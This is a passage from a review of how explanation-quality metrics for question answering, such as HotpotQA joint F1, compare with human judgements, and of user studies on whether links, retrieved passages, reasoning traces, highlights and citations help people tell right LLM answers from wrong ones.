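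Schuff and colleagues also ranked the models by each automatic score and each measure of human performance, and concluded that their scores predict behaviour better than F1 does. The evidence for this is weak because the published rankings are consistent only with a comparison of the three models, without the annotations. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings will be identical or exactly reversed a third of the time. In the table that compares ten human measures with 19 automatic scores, 62 of the 190 pairs of rankings are identical or exactly reversed, and about 63 would be by chance.

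### Systems from the leaderboard

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study with ten systems from HotpotQA's public leaderboard and five artificial systems built from the annotations, such as one that gives correct answers with random sentences as evidence. The study had 75 crowd workers, five for each system, and each worker saw 25 questions from a pool of 100. The table shows some of the results.

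| System | Joint F1 | Evidence "helps me to decide" if the answer is correct (1–7) | Usability (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT, the best real system tested | 76.5 | 6.2 | 97.5 |
| IRC, a lower-ranked real system | 59.2 | 6.3 | 83.3 |
| Right answers, annotated evidence | 100.0 | 6.2 | 83.3 |
| Right answers, every sentence supplied | 11.8 | 5.6 | 85.8 |
| Random answers, annotated evidence | 1.9 | 5.4 | 20.8 |
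| Right answers, random sentences | 0.0 | 2.4 | 15.8 |

Random answers paired with the annotated evidence have a joint F1 near zero, but people still found that evidence fairly helpful, probably because it let them see that the answers were wrong. This supports the earlier objection that joint F1 gives no credit for an explanation that exposes a mistake. The annotations, which score 100 by definition, tied for ninth of 15 on usability. Small differences in usability mean little with five raters per system, but a perfect joint F1 didn't guarantee the highest rating.

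Most correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. Schuff and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together. Answer scores were grouped with people's ratings of whether answers were correct, and the answer-location score was grouped with people's ratings of the explanations. Joint F1 was grouped with the evidence scores and no human ratings.

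It would still be a poor metric for developers to optimize. The artificial system that listed every sentence scored 0.998 on it, while S2G-large, a real system, scored 0.12 even though people rated its evidence 6.1 out of 7 for helpfulness.

The correlation between joint F1 and human ratings also weakened over time, from moderately positive among early submissions to negative for some ratings among later ones. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. The later systems' scores may instead have been too similar for five raters per system to tell them apart.

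They recommend ranking systems on several measures without combining them. A system is in first place if no other system beats it on at least one measure while matching or beating it on the rest. They then remove the first-place systems and repeat the comparison to find second place, and so on. When they applied this to six human measures, eight of the 15 systems tied for first, including the one with random answers and annotated evidence. They acknowledge that using too many measures for too few systems can put nearly every system in first place.

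This study mainly measured how helpful people found the evidence, whereas the 2020 study tested whether they judged the answers correctly.

### Links, passages and written explanations

Language models often support their answers with links or written reasoning. Recent studies compare these kinds of support, and several measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. These studies do not compare systems with higher and lower evidence scores.

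*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) had 308 people answer two-choice factual questions after seeing a model's response. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details extracted from science articles. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. *HoT* (2025) tested 63 students on maths and reading questions, with or without highlights on the key facts in the model's reasoning. About 30% of the answers were wrong in Irons and colleagues' study, and half were wrong in the other three.

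| Study | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Irons and colleagues (calculated from averages) | Whole article | 91% | 26% |
| | Three retrieved passages | 84% | 19% |
| | Explanation | 98% | 60% |
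| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| *HoT* | Plain reasoning | 78.8% | 27.8% |
| | Highlighted reasoning | 84.5% | 45.2% |

Explanations that argue for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. People accepted fewer wrong answers when shown links or retrieved passages than when shown these explanations. Acceptance of wrong answers was high in the first study partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had answered incorrectly.

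Irons and colleagues' explanations were a particularly hard test because the researchers told the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that another AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations from a model that had checked the answer might have done less harm. People were faster with the explanations, though, taking 25 seconds per judgement, compared with 33 with passages and 46 with the whole article.

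In Palod and colleagues' study, people had the same overall accuracy with reasoning traces as with arguments for and against an answer (60.4%). With the traces, they accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. They accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided arguments, but each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the 7-point drop could be due to chance. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people distinguish right from wrong answers.

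#### Where the highlights are

In *HoT*, highlighting made people quicker (47 seconds against 62) but worse at catching mistakes. Its highlights mark facts in the model's own response, which repeats the question. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) instead highlights evidence on the source web page. In a test with 92 people and a mix of right and wrong answers, this raised the accuracy of their judgements from 65% to 77% and slightly reduced the time they took. One plausible reason for the difference is that a highlight on the source takes people to something they can check, while a highlight in the response may only make the response look more careful.

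*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) also reports that people judged correct claims more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate when they could see the steps of a data analysis. However, the interface marked incorrect claims in red, so people may have relied only on the colour.

#### How often the model is right

Whether a kind of support helps overall depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right a share q of the time, the share of answers that people judge correctly is

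q × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong answers rejected).

The highlights in *HoT* raised people's accuracy in judging answers by 5.7 points when the model was right and lowered it by 17.4 points when the model was wrong, so they would improve judgement overall only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time. By the same calculation, adding an explanation to the links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* would help if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. Many current models would pass both thresholds on ordinary questions, but the highlights and explanations would still lead users to accept more of the models' mistakes.

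#### Links that nobody opens

Citations can make people trust an answer without helping them check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* that even random citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers. Trust was lower when people checked the citations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2% if they hadn't, though those who opened links may also have been more careful. The links in that experiment were real and mostly accurate. The audit by Onweller and colleagues found that citations in actual use are often worse, so they might help less.

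#### What people notice in an explanation

A flawed explanation can help people if its flaw is visible. One wrong response in the same study included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. When people were given a wrong answer, they answered correctly 30.3% of the time if the explanation was contradictory, as in this example, and 16.7% of the time if it was consistent.

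Missing information is harder to spot. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning about a moral scenario contained an error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail and 39.4% with a missing step. They reported one in 15.5% of explanations with no planted error. The missing steps resemble Schuff and colleagues' silent facts, which suggests that readers often won't notice when an explanation leaves out something important.

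People's own sense of what helped is also unreliable. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the one-sided arguments helpful in 83.0% of cases, more than any other kind of support, but those arguments led them to accept the most wrong answers. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they didn't, but they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). The high ratings Bhambri and colleagues reported for short, rule-built traces, and the helpfulness ratings in the leaderboard study, could likewise overstate how much those explanations help people catch mistakes.
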